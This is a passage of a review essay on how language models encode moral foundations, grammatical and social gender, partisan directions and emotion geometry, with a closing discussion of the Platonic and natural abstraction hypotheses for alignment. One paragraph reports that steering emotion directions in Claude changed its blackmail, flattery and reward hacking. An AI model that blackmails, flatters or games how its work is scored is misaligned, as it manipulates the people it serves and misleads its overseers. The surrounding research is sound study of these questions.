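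Some controls rule out simpler versions of the objection. The probes were at chance (51 per cent) on OLMo 2 1B before training and reached 97 per cent after 5,000 steps, so the directions do not come from the architecture alone. Pairing each moral sentence with its own neutral one also matters. When Reblitz-Richardson contrasted six non-moral concepts with one shared set of neutral sentences, their average cosine rose to 0.53, so a carelessly constructed dataset can produce a larger shared component than morality does. The Reddit posts are a stronger control because their writers were not trying to illustrate a foundation.

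A test on independently written scenarios is less reassuring. In OLMo 2 7B, Reblitz-Richardson computed directions from 30 published scenarios and compared them with those from the original sentences. The two directions for the same foundation had a cosine of only 0.07 to 0.21. Directions for different foundations within the original data averaged 0.41 by the same method, though at another layer. The directions seem to depend more on who wrote the examples than on which foundation they illustrate. But with only five published scenarios per foundation, noise could account for much of the mismatch.

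The objection is strongest when researchers remove the labels. Reblitz-Richardson clustered the activations of the moral sentences without labels, and the clusters' agreement with the foundations was at most 0.032, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The model's activations contain information about the foundations but differ mainly in other ways.

Lu, Song and Wang also started without moral labels in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (2025). They asked Qwen2.5 14B to support or oppose 175 statements on topics such as abortion and computed the principal components of its activations. The first component explained 26.3 per cent of the variation and had a correlation of 0.89 with the model's verdict, far higher than any other component. The same axis separated true from false statements about the order of letters, and steering along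 it could make the model argue that "ice" comes before "house" in the alphabet. All eight models they tested had such an axis.

This result is a reason for caution when steering models on moral questionnaires, because a push towards agreement could look like a change in values. It does not show that moral concerns form a single scale, because Lu and colleagues asked for verdicts, and a model could use one scale for its verdicts while keeping the reasons for them separate. It also does not support the harm theory, since an axis that covers the alphabet is not specifically about harm.

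Sparse autoencoders learn their features without moral labels, but researchers can reintroduce the labels when they interpret the features. Yu and colleagues picked the features closest to their labelled directions and asked GPT-5.1 which moral foundation, if any, each one matched. Experts checked the answers and corrected about 8 per cent. One feature still labelled "authority" after this check is active on mentions of assistants, including assistant professors.

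A more direct control would be to sort the same sentences by another theory, such as the seven kinds of cooperation that the anthropologist Oliver Curry and others propose, and into arbitrary groups of the same size. If the foundations gave clearer and more specific directions than these alternatives, that would be evidence that the model's representations of morality are organised more like the foundations than like the other groupings.

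### Moral directions across languages

A different set of categories can also produce usable directions. In *Same Values, Different Languages?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used twelve Chinese social values, including harmony, patriotism and the rule of law. They had DeepSeek-V3.2 generate dilemmas in Chinese on topics from the newspaper *People's Daily*. Human reviewers kept 14,400 of these, which the researchers translated into five other languages. Each dilemma had one option that upheld a value and one that sacrificed it. The direction was the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of option.

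Directions computed from Chinese text also steered models towards the values in English, Japanese, Russian, Arabic and Spanish. This suggests that the models represent these choices similarly across languages, much as they do word meanings. However, the option that sacrificed the value always favoured short-term or personal gain, so all twelve directions may partly represent unselfishness. The models' preferences before steering depended more on language. Mistral 7B's average agreement with the value-upholding options was 63.6 in Chinese and 88.1 in English.

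Skórski tested whether the foundations survive translation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 translated about 50,000 English social media posts into Polish, and linear classifiers then predicted the original labels from embeddings of the Polish text. Their AUROC, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, was typically only 0.01 to 0.02 lower than in English. The moral cues therefore survive translation, but because the posts and labels come from the English data, the experiment does not show that Polish writers would divide moral concerns in the same way.

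Behaviour varies more than these results suggest. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) tested nine models on moral dilemmas in English and Chinese, with the models writing their reasoning in either language. Changing the language of the reasoning shifted verdicts by 7.2 percentage points on average, about twice as much as changing the language of the dilemma (3.5 points). Li and colleagues also predicted verdicts better when they divided authority into family and institutional authority, a distinction with roots in Confucian ethics. This is further evidence that the standard list is not the only workable one.

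In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared the moral judgments of 13 open models with those of speakers of six languages. The models matched English speakers best, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.75, compared with 0.62 for Chinese speakers and 0.32 for Hindi speakers. Yet the best model's explanations were similar across languages, and they appealed most often to consequences in every language except Hindi. Farid and colleagues conclude that changing the language changes a model's judgments without giving it the moral outlook of that language's speakers. The models' weaker command of Hindi could also explain part of the low score.

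### Numbers with cultural meanings

Some numerals have moral or cultural associations. For example, 666 is the number of the beast in the Bible, 7 is lucky in many cultures, and 888 stands for prosperity in China. In *Emergent Inference-Time Semantic Contamination via In-Context Priming*, Abram (2026) tested whether putting such numbers in the prompt, without further training, affects a model's answer to an unrelated question. Earlier research had found that training a model further on numbers with sinister associations could lead to harmful answers elsewhere.

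Except in the baseline condition, each prompt contained five examples in which the request "Think about a number" was answered with a number. The model then had to choose 20 historical or fictional guests for a dinner party. The experiment had ten conditions, including the baseline, with 100 runs of each. Abram counted how many guests were dark or authoritarian figures. These are some of the sets.

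| Condition | Examples |
|---|---|
| Neutral numbers | 284, 517, 371, 742, 853 |
| Lucky or spiritual | 7, 108, 888, 777, 1001 |
| Taboo | 13, 23, 69, 420, 666 |
| Emergency and crime | 112, 187, 911, 999, 5150 |
| Extremist codes | 14, 18, 1312, 88, 1488 |
| Nonsense words | blarn, trivok, snem, plor, draset |

Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three models tested, chose much the same guests in every condition. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose more dark figures, and after the extremist codes a few of its lists contained only Nazi leaders. Claude Opus 4.6 shifted in the same direction, but only a quarter to half as much, and it never produced such a list.

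What the numbers mean seems to matter, since those extreme lists followed the extremist codes. But Sonnet's choices also became darker after the lucky numbers, so part of the effect must come from simply having irrelevant examples in the prompt. After the nonsense words, Sonnet wrote more nonsense instead of doing the task in about 40 per cent of runs. The experiment tested numbers in sets of five, so it cannot show the effect of 666 or 888 alone.

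Abram attributes Haiku's stability to a lack of the necessary cultural associations. Haiku may instead have learned the associations but ignored the examples. Asking it what the numbers mean would test this. Opus may have shifted less because it treated the examples as irrelevant, or because safety training kept the worst names out of its answers. The study examined only the models' output, so it does not show how they represent the numbers.

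Many of these associations belong to the written numeral rather than the quantity. The extremist code 88 stands for HH, because H is the eighth letter of the Latin alphabet. In base twelve, eighty-eight would be written 74 and would no longer stand for HH. Seven could still be considered lucky, since it is written 7 in both bases and people also associate luck with seven things.

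## Gender, political and emotional categories

The word for "table" is feminine in French (la table) and masculine in German (der Tisch). Grammatical gender is a convention, like base ten, since the object is the same in both languages. But these languages also use masculine and feminine forms to distinguish men from women, so a model could learn to connect a noun's grammatical gender with ideas about people. Political and emotional categories have no comparable notation, and the evidence for them depends more on the labels researchers supply, as it does for morality.

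### Grammatical gender and social gender

In 2016, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues used pairs such as "he" and "she" to derive a gender direction in word vectors. Xiao and Li (2026) recount in *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts* that studies from that period found "engineer" and "doctor" closer to masculine pronouns and "nurse" and "secretary" closer to feminine words. The usual remedy was to remove the gender direction from every vector. In French or Spanish, this can confuse social stereotypes with grammatical gender, which even the word for "table" must have.

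To separate the two, Xiao and Li collected about 6,000 nouns for inanimate things in each of these languages, half masculine and half feminine. They put each noun into ten neutral sentences and took its final-layer activation from older models that read text but do not write it, such as BETO for Spanish and CamemBERT for French. The grammatical direction g is the average for masculine nouns minus the average for feminine nouns, rescaled to length 1. Removing it from a vector e gives

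e′ = e − (e · g) g.

They then measured gaps along another direction, based on words for men and women. In BETO, removing g eliminated 98.0 per cent of the gap between masculine and feminine nouns, while pairs of occupations such as actor and actriz kept 92.1 per cent of theirs. In CamemBERT, the figures were 98.9 and 78.4 per cent. (The paper also defines the gaps along g itself, but they would then be zero after the removal.)

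The high scores for nouns are almost guaranteed. Since g is the difference between the two averages, removing it makes them equal, and with thousands of nouns the averages for held-out nouns will be nearly equal too. The occupations are more informative. They lost 8 to 24 per cent of their gap, depending on the model and language, so grammatical and social gender seem to be mostly separate. Some loss is expected, because actor and actriz also differ in grammatical gender. The experiment does not show whether the models use either direction.

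Grammatical gender can also influence what a model produces. Saeed, Raza and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Content*, tested three image generators with 200 nouns whose grammatical gender contradicts the gender stereotype, 40 each from French, Spanish, German, Italian and Russian. For example, the French "une sentinelle" (a guard) is feminine, while the German "der Wildfang" (a tomboy) is masculine. The researchers also translated the prompts into English and Chinese, then used other models to classify the people in the 28,800 images as male or female.

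For masculine nouns, 73 per cent of the people depicted were men, compared with 22 per cent for the English translations. Feminine nouns had a much weaker effect. Averaging the results for the individual generators and languages gives 38 per cent women for feminine nouns and 35 per cent for their English translations, although the paper's abstract gives 28 per cent for English. In German and Russian, DALL-E 3 drew fewer women for feminine nouns than for their English translations.

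A general tendency to draw men in these five languages could produce much of this pattern. It would greatly raise the share of men for stereotypically female concepts and have little effect on concepts that already suggested men. This tendency is plausible because, as *Man Made Language Models?* (2025) explains, French uses the masculine for mixed groups and for people whose gender is unknown. It probably does not explain the whole pattern, since feminine nouns produced 18 percentage points more women than the Chinese translations did. Adding nouns whose grammatical gender matches the stereotype would help separate this tendency from the effect of grammatical gender.

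### Abstract words and men

Words can have male or female associations even in languages without grammatical gender. Guilbeault and Desikan (2026), in *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models*, measured these associations in twelve models for about 103,000 English words and phrases. The models ranged from word2vec and GloVe to GPT-2 and a recent text-embedding model from OpenAI. The gender axis g came from five pairs: man/woman, him/her, he/she, male/female and boy/girl. Guilbeault and Desikan subtracted the female vector from the male one in each pair, averaged the differences and scored every other term w by

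cos(e(w), g),

which is positive for a male association and negative for a female one.

They compared the scores with people's ratings of how concrete each term is, from 1 for abstract to 5 for concrete. Terms with male associations tended to be more abstract in all twelve models, with an average correlation of −0.174. The most female tenth of terms had an average concreteness of 3.42, and the most male tenth 2.83. Among words for acts of communication, "crying" and "whisper" were female and concrete, while "justify" and "condone" were male and abstract. The correlation is small, accounting for about 3 per cent of the variation in concreteness, and was weaker for single words alone, at −0.085.

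The associations also differed by part of speech. The table gives the averages in standard deviations from each model's mean, where positive values indicate male associations.

| | Single words | Phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Verbs | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| Adverbs | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Nouns for things | −0.12 | −0.21 |

Abstractness does not fully explain these differences, because adjectives and event nouns are also abstract but had no male association. Guilbeault and Desikan link the result for verbs and adverbs to the stereotype that men act.

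English writers long used "he" and "man" for people in general, often in abstract discussion, and both words helped to define the axis. This convention could have contributed to the result, but it is unlikely to be the main cause. The correlation also appeared in word vectors for Dutch, Estonian, Mandarin and Persian, where it ranged from −0.11 to −0.27 and the axes were defined by words for relatives and social roles. Persian and Estonian have no grammatical gender and use one pronoun for both "he" and "she".

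Guilbeault and Desikan found a possible source of the association between abstract words and men in word vectors by studying 11 million images from Google searches. Abstract search terms returned pictures of people slightly more often than concrete ones, and 67 per cent of the faces were male. If pictures of abstract ideas often show people, and most of the people shown are men, abstract ideas will acquire male associations. Among terms that returned any faces, the more abstract ones had a larger share of male faces, but the correlation between concreteness and that share was only −0.07. The word vectors came from text, so the images can only suggest how a similar process might work in writing.

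The same pattern appears in what people and models write. Guilbeault and Desikan used existing data in which both had listed the first words they associated with a cue. More concrete cues drew less male responses, with average correlations of −0.18 for people, −0.22 for Llama 3, −0.18 for Claude 3.5 Haiku and −0.14 for Mistral. These correlations do not show that the gender axis inside a model causes its responses.

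Models also represent ways of writing associated with men or women. *It's How You Ask* (2026) reports that probes on Llama 3.2 3B distinguished gender-associated phrasing with 98.8 per cent accuracy, but identified the gender of the name signed at the end of a prompt with only 71.7 per cent. The paper concludes that explicit signs of identity contribute less to the model's computation than phrasing does. However, the probes used activations averaged over the whole prompt, of which a name is only a small part.

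### A direction between two American parties

In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) used 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress to look for a partisan direction in Llama 3.1 8B. For each layer, Tam trained a linear probe to predict from the activations whether a Republican or a Democrat had written the tweet. The probes' AUROC was near 0.5 (chance) at the start of the network, passed 0.92 at layer 14 and reached 0.945 at layer 18. When Tam asked the model directly for the author's party, the model was right only 64.4 per cent of the time.

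The direction between the two parties' average activations had an AUROC of 0.715, much lower than the trained probe's. Tam concludes that partisanship occupies more than one dimension. If tweets by the same politician were in both the training and test data, the probe could also have improved its score by recognising individual authors.

Tam then steered the model along the probe's direction while it completed 150 prompts. For "Medicare for All would", steering one way produced a promise of comprehensive insurance, and steering the other way produced "a nightmare for taxpayers". The steered completions also included invented quotations attributed to real politicians from the matching side. But steering did not always change the position. Steering either way led to criticism of both repealing Obamacare and adding judges to the Supreme Court. Removing the direction did not make every answer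 neutral. These examples show that the direction can influence political content, but not how often it reverses a stance.

The direction also reflects the topics of 2016 to 2023, when the tweets were written. Tam used a sparse autoencoder to break it into narrower features. One Republican feature activated on attacks on the administration over taxes, immigration enforcement, censorship and energy, and one Democratic feature activated on voting rights. A probe trained on text from another decade, when the parties disagreed about other things, might find a different direction.

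A single axis between two parties suits the United States better than many other countries, because an American politician's views on separate issues often go together. *L(u)PIN* (2024) describes the standard method for placing American politicians on a left-right scale using their votes, and warns that one dimension may not suit every democracy. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) uses two axes for European parties, one for economic policy and one that runs from green and liberal to traditional and nationalist values. *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (2025) looks for separate directions inside models for different political dimensions.

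Tam acknowledges that the direction is whatever separates Republican from Democratic tweets. One could test how specific it is to American politics by applying the same probe to parties in other countries, especially those that combine positions differently, such as by supporting both free markets and liberal social policy. If the probe placed these parties inconsistently, the direction would depend on how American parties combine positions.

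### How a persona rearranges the axes

The meaning of a political direction also depends on its relation to other concepts. Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, built 32 axes from pairs of opposites, such as good/bad and soft/hard. Each axis f is the average difference between ten pairs of activations:

a_f = (1/10) Σ (h(positive wordⱼ) − h(negative wordⱼ)).

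On each of these axes, the positions of 360 words correlated positively with the matching ratings from 1,750 people in the United States, with correlations from about 0.3 to above 0.8. The angles between the axes also followed the correlations between ratings in the survey. As a result, steering a model along one axis affected its answers about others. If a model represents "beautiful" and "soft" in similar directions, steering its answers about a piano toward "beautiful" also moves them toward "soft".

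In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) tested whether giving a model a political role changes these relations. They told models to respond "as an American liberal Democrat" or "as an American conservative Republican", then rebuilt 33 axes under each instruction. The table shows the cosine similarity between the liberal-conservative axis and five others in Llama 3.1 8B. A positive number means the liberal end aligns with the word on the left.

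| | Liberal persona | Conservative persona |
|---|---|---|
| Us | 0.52 | −0.48 |
| Good | 0.39 | −0.47 |
| Successful | 0.40 | −0.45 |
| Strong | 0.37 | −0.46 |
| Wise | 0.39 | −0.37 |

Without a persona, all five values were between −0.03 and 0.10. Other relations changed less. The liberal persona aligned "collective" with "good", while the conservative persona made the two nearly unrelated. The conservative persona also weakly aligned "masculine" with "strong" and "good".

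The researchers repeated the analysis on seven other models, including Qwen models from China and Ministral models from the French company Mistral. For each model, they subtracted the conservative persona's cosines from the liberal persona's, which gave 528 differences. These differences had an average correlation of 0.84 between models, and 0.64 with the differences between word vectors trained on liberal and conservative American news, podcasts and campaign emails. This is good evidence that the personas reproduce associations in American partisan writing, whatever the developer's country. It does not show which axes the models would use for French or Chinese politics.

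Kozlowski and colleagues measured the activations just before the model began its reply, so part of the change may come from preparing to answer in character. When they averaged over the whole prompt, the pattern was almost the same but about half as strong. Steering showed that the changed relations also affect answers. The side effects of steering under each persona matched that persona's own axes better than the other persona's. For the conservative persona, for example, the correlation was 0.74 with its own axes and 0.57 with the other persona's.

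The personas also moved the model's representations of controversial claims along directions for truth and morality. The researchers trained three kinds of probe on uncontroversial statements without a persona, then applied them to controversial ones. For factual claims that liberals usually accept, the ordinary linear probe gave a median probability of truth of 86 per cent without a persona and 98 per cent with the liberal one. With the conservative persona, the median was well below 50 per cent for all three probes. Accuracy on uncontroversial statements generally stayed high under both personas. Because the probes were the same throughout, the shifts came from changes in how the model represented the controversial claims.

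### What models answer about politics

Some studies measure models' answers rather than these internal directions. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, define a model's ideology as a pattern of stated positions, not as a belief. They asked 43 models to vote on 1,221 bills from Congress, decide Supreme Court cases and answer survey questions, then placed the models on the same scales as American legislators, judges and voters. Many models looked moderate overall because strongly liberal positions on some topics offset strongly conservative ones on others. So a model can have a clear internal partisan direction without giving consistently partisan answers.

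Other researchers use the Political Compass, a questionnaire with an economic and a social axis. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), five models stayed on the economic left in English, Spanish and French, although their exact positions varied. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) found significant differences between languages in every model it tested. Larger models generally moved towards the libertarian left, but Llama 3.1 70B's answers in Turkish and Slovenian remained among its most centrist. These differences could come from what people write in each language, the translation of the questions or the model's command of the language.

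In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (2026), instructions that pushed a model in one political direction tended to move its economic and social answers together. A single internal direction would produce this pattern, but so would two separate directions that usually change together in the training text, so the paper does not treat its results as evidence for any particular mechanism.

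### Emotions arranged by pleasantness and intensity

Psychologists often describe emotions by valence, which runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal, which runs from calm to excited. Joy and anger are both high in arousal but opposite in valence. In 2026, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic found that directions for 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 vary mainly along these two dimensions. In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) repeats their method on Gemma 2 27B, a model trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant.

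Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude write 205,200 short stories, 1,200 for each of 171 emotions. They averaged the model's activations from the fiftieth token of each story onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear. The direction for an emotion is the average over its stories minus the average for all 171 emotions. They also removed directions along which activations varied strongly in emotionally neutral dialogues. Hollowell generated new stories with the same model and prompts. The table compares the first two principal components and their correlations with human ratings.

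| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Variation along the first component | about 27% | 26.7% |
| Variation along the second component | about 14% | 13.4% |
| Correlation with human ratings of valence | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Correlation with human ratings of arousal | 0.66 | 0.67 |

Hollowell does not count arousal as replicated, despite the similar correlation, because the correlation appeared only in late layers and with the full set of emotions. Valence was more stable. It already correlated at 0.48 with human ratings in Gemma's embeddings, before any context, compared with 0.18 for arousal. The principal components were computed without the human ratings, but Claude wrote the stories for both studies, so the similarity between the two models could partly reflect how Claude portrays emotions.

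Two other studies used Reddit comments that people had labelled by emotion. In one of them, *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, Choi and Weber (2026) treated two emotions as far apart if a probe could easily distinguish their activations. The resulting maps matched human ratings of valence and arousal in 36 of 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B and 17 of 32 layers of Mistral 7B. They used only comments that the model had labelled correctly, about 19 per cent for Gemma and 14 per cent for Mistral, which may have favoured the clearest examples.

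In Choi and Weber's maps, the emotions form a V, with neutral at the point and strong positive and negative emotions along the two arms. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, found a circle in Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen3 models. The shapes may differ because of the methods, since Sun, Yan and colleagues fitted the valence and arousal axes to the models' own ratings of emotion words, while Choi and Weber used ratings only after drawing their maps. Psychologists have proposed both shapes for human emotions.

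Sun and colleagues also tested their axes against people's ratings of 44,728 English words and found a correlation of 0.71 for valence but only 0.23 for arousal. They suggest that arousal depends more on the situation, which a single word does not convey. Steering Llama along the valence axis made its text more pleasant or unpleasant by up to about 0.75 points on a five-point scale. Steering towards higher arousal made the text more intense with little effect on its pleasantness.

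According to Choi and Weber, Sofroniew and colleagues found that steering emotion directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 influenced blackmail, flattery and reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, as well as tone. Hollowell did not repeat those steering experiments on Gemma, so the replication supports the findings about how the emotions are arranged but not those about their effects on behaviour.

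The valence and arousal axes come from decades of research in which people rated words. In the 1950s, the psychologist Charles Osgood and colleagues asked people to place words on scales such as good/bad, strong/weak and active/passive, and found that three dimensions explained most of the answers. Valence corresponds to good/bad and arousal to active/passive. Kozlowski and Boutyline found that the first component of their 32 axes also ran from good to bad, both in the survey and in the models, although most of the 360 words did not name emotions. The valence direction may therefore partly reflect a general contrast between good and bad.

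These studies used English text, English emotion words and ratings of English words, so it is still unclear how far the arrangement depends on language. People can have pleasant and unpleasant experiences without having words for them, but the division into 171 named emotions depends on vocabulary. A model trained on a language with different emotion words should have different points on the map, even if the two axes stayed the same.

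## What inherited categories mean for AI alignment

If a model picks up base ten from text, it seems natural to expect that it picks up moral and social divisions in the same way. This matters for AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act as people intend, because people state their intentions in words such as "fair" and "harmful". Written out, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

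1. Language models absorb arbitrary features of notation from text.
2. Moral and social categories reach the models through the same text.
3. Therefore, models absorb those categories too, including their arbitrary parts.

### Testing the steps

The first premise is true of some notations but not all. The vectors that models use for numbers have periodic patterns that match base ten, but larger models represent a Serbian sentence in much the same way whichever alphabet it is written in. Models seem to keep a feature of notation when it helps them predict what comes next. Moral categories probably help with prediction too. If writers in some community treat disobedience as a kind of disloyalty, a model that groups the two will predict their writing better.

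The second premise is mostly true, although developers also train models on ratings, demonstrations and written principles. A bigger difference is that nearly all writers use base ten but disagree about fairness. A model that predicts all of them has to learn several ideas of fairness and who holds each one. It can therefore represent a category without applying it by default, as a historian can explain feudal rank without believing in it. The political personas described earlier suggest that models do this, because they reversed whether "liberal" aligned with "good".

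The step to the conclusion is the weakest part of the argument. Seven times eight is written 56 in base ten and 48 in base twelve, but the quantity is the same, and a model that answers fifty-four is wrong in both. Researchers can therefore change the notation, keep the quantity fixed and attribute any difference inside the model to the notation. But suppose two people pick six and four baskets of apples and earn £100 together. Equal shares would be £50 each, and shares in proportion to their work would be £60 and £40. These are different divisions, not two notations for the same one, and there is no agreed correct answer to check them against.

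Grammatical gender passes the same test as base ten. The test often can't be applied to classifying people by gender, because people who disagree about the classification often disagree about what the categories describe, so the test has no agreed meaning to hold fixed.

Comparing cultures is only a partial substitute. Categories may vary because cultures differ in what they know, and even an arbitrary convention, such as counting in tens, can be shared by most of the world. So although the argument makes it likely that models absorb human moral categories, we cannot use it to identify the arbitrary parts or tell how large they are.

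### Convergence on the world

One reply is that different models arrive at the same categories, so the categories are not arbitrary. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks trained on different data and tasks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In this analogy, images and sentences are the shadows, and the networks use them to reconstruct the real things.

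Huh and colleagues compared a vision model with a language model using 1,024 images from Wikipedia and their captions. For each image, they listed the ten other images that the vision model represented most similarly, then made a matching list for its caption in the language model. The score is the average share of items that appear on both lists. Better language models scored higher, but the scores reached only 0.16 out of 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether this is strong agreement. They expect agreement to increase as models grow, because fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, and because large networks are better at finding the best solution and favour simple ones.

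Their mathematical argument concerns networks that learn to distinguish things that occur together from random pairs. The dot product of two vectors in such a network approaches, up to a constant,

PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))].

Suppose snow is present 10 per cent of the time, ice 10 per cent, and both together 5 per cent. Their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is log(0.05/(0.1 × 0.1)), or about 1.6. If each thing always produces one kind of image and one word, these probabilities are the same in images and in text, so an image network and a text network learn the same value. In a partial check using colours, vectors computed from how often colours occur together in images had roughly the same arrangement as those from language models, and both resembled human colour perception.

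The same derivation implies that notation should not affect a model's representations, because replacing every numeral with its base-twelve equivalent relabels the events without changing any probability. Real models' representations do reflect base ten, partly because tokenizers split numerals and partly because people prefer round numbers. But that preference is a fact about the world, so a model that learns it has learned something true about people who count in tens. Models could converge on a perfectly accurate picture of the world and still agree on conventions, because the world includes people who follow them.

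The argument also requires a one-to-one match between events and observations. Huh and colleagues give "I believe in the freedom of speech" as a counterexample, since it is easy to write but hard to convey in an image. Most moral categories are hard to convey in images too. The hypothesis predicts that larger models will reproduce the biases in their data more accurately instead of exaggerating them, so it gives no reason to expect that scale will remove social bias. Huh and colleagues add that researchers often try to imitate human reasoning, which could make models converge on human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

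### How much agreement there is

Later work found that part of the apparent convergence comes from the way researchers measure it. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identified two causes. With a limited number of examples, networks with longer vectors look more alike by chance on many measures. Networks with more layers also offer more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. To correct for both, they shuffled the examples so that captions no longer matched images and recalculated the score many times. If only 5 per cent of the shuffled scores exceed τ, the corrected version of a score s is

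max(0, (s − τ) / (1 − τ)).

The correction turns a raw score of 0.40 into 0.14 when τ is 0.30. It lowered the correlation between a measure of overall similarity and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for the nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models increasingly agree on which items are neighbours, but not on the distances between them. They call this the Aristotelian hypothesis and present it as a weaker form of the Platonic one.

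Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, question whether models agree even on which items are neighbours. Among 1,024 images, the nearest match to a photograph of a car may be the only other car. Among millions, a vision model's nearest match may be a car in the same pose, while a language model's may be a caption about the same make. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million items, the agreement score for one pair of models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Scores for pairs of the same kind of model, such as two vision models, stayed stable. Neither stronger language models nor richer captions produced detailed agreement.

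Koepke and colleagues conclude that image and text models share broad categories but arrange the items within them differently. They compare this with the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's idea of the Umwelt, the separate perceptual world of each species. They consider the neighbourhoods in Gröger and colleagues' study coarse too, because ten neighbours make up about 1 per cent of the 1,024 items in the collection.

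Researchers also disagree about what should count as convergence. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) describes four studies that used different criteria and reached conflicting conclusions about the same models. According to *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026), the hypothesis is neither true nor false until someone specifies which differences between representations to ignore. If any linear transformation is allowed, almost any two models can be made to match on a small sample, much as a flexible probe can put seven weekdays on any circle. If all distances must be equal, models of different widths will generally fail to match. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) agrees that models share semantic structure but argues that there is no reason to describe it as convergence on an underlying reality.

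For inherited categories, the dispute matters less than what these studies compared. Similar representations of cars in vision and language models are evidence about visible objects, but comparison with a vision model can do little to test a language model's division between fairness and loyalty.

### Concepts that any good learner would find

The alignment researcher John Wentworth did most of the work to develop the natural abstraction hypothesis. *Natural Abstractions*, a critique by Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan, states it as the claim that many cognitive systems learn to use similar abstractions. An abstraction here is a summary that keeps the information useful elsewhere and drops local detail.

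*Natural Latents: The Concepts* gives a simple example. Alice draws random green and purple lines, copies only the green ones and sends the copy to Bob, who adds purple lines of his own. Someone who wants to predict Bob's picture from Alice's needs to remember only the green lines. If A and B are the two pictures and M is the set of green lines, then

P(A, B | M) = P(A | M) P(B | M),

which means that once M is known, neither picture gives further information about the other. M can also be recovered from either picture alone. A summary with both properties is a natural latent.

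In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two agents that make the same predictions about an environment but explain them with different internal concepts. They prove that one agent can express its concept in terms of the other's if the natural latent conditions hold. Without further assumptions, no more general conditions guarantee this.

Such concepts can depend on convention. Base ten qualifies as a natural latent of human text because either half of the books in a library would be enough to show that people count in tens. Fairness might not qualify. If the writers of one half used the word to mean equal shares and the writers of the other half used it to mean proportional shares, a reader of either half could not recover the other meaning. Something more general, such as resentment of cheats, might still be recoverable from both. The theorem also assumes that the agents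 already agree in their predictions about the same observations, and people and language models only partly do.

In Wentworth's approach, described in *The Plan − 2025 Update*, researchers would look through an AI's internal concepts for a good alignment target and redirect the system towards it. If the AI's concept of what people value came from one group's writing, the redirected system would pursue that group's version of human values.

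There is little direct evidence. Jenner, Lang and Chan criticise the natural abstractions programme's progress, research methods and relevance to alignment. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates that one to ten full-time researchers work on the programme. It also lists the Platonic paper among its outputs, so the two proposals rely on some of the same evidence.

### Convergence through shared text

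A third explanation is that models agree because they learn from similar text and use similar tokenizers. Fu and colleagues call this convergent evolution, after traits that unrelated animals evolve under similar conditions, such as the eyes of vertebrates and octopuses. If this explanation is right, changing the text or the tokenizer will change what the models agree on.

In controlled experiments, changing the training text or the base changed what a probe could read from the number vectors, which supports this explanation. The spikes did not guarantee that a probe could read the digits, so similar-looking vectors are poor evidence that two models have learned the same concept.

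*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for whole models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Randomly initialised models were more similar to one another than trained ones were, which suggests that much of the similarity comes from the architecture. Among trained models, similarity was greatest on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. The paper attributes the remaining similarity to shared architecture and data statistics rather than to a common model of reality.

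These explanations can all be right about different categories. A shared condition can be a fact of nature. Eyes, for example, evolved separately because light behaves the same way everywhere. The circle of months partly reflects real seasons, while the period of ten depends on the human choice of base ten.

Moral categories could be natural abstractions or products of the text that models share. Agreement among existing language models cannot show which, because their training texts overlap. A better test would train one model only on writing from communities that favour equal shares, and another only on writing from communities that reward contribution. If shared text is the main cause of agreement, the models' representations of fairness should differ about as much as the writing does. If fairness is a natural abstraction, the representations should still have a common core. Under the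 Platonic hypothesis, they should become more alike as the models grow and learn from more varied data. It would be difficult to separate the effect of moral views from that of other differences between the communities.

### Easier to instruct, and easier to misread

Inherited categories help both users and researchers. A user can ask for a fair summary of a dispute without defining fairness, because the model has learned how people use the word. Researchers could use human labels to find the directions for moral concerns and emotions described earlier only because the models had learned something close to what the labels describe. A system that categorised social life in a completely unfamiliar way might be as capable, but people would find it much harder to instruct or check.

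The same familiarity can hide a bias. Suppose a company asks a model to rank complaints by seriousness. If the model learned mainly from writers who consider insults to individuals worse than insults to elders, its ranking will favour that view, and the scores won't show that another order was possible. Base ten causes no comparable harm, since converting a sum to another base doesn't change who gets what. The finding that models' moral judgments most closely match those of English speakers suggests that such bias is a practical concern.

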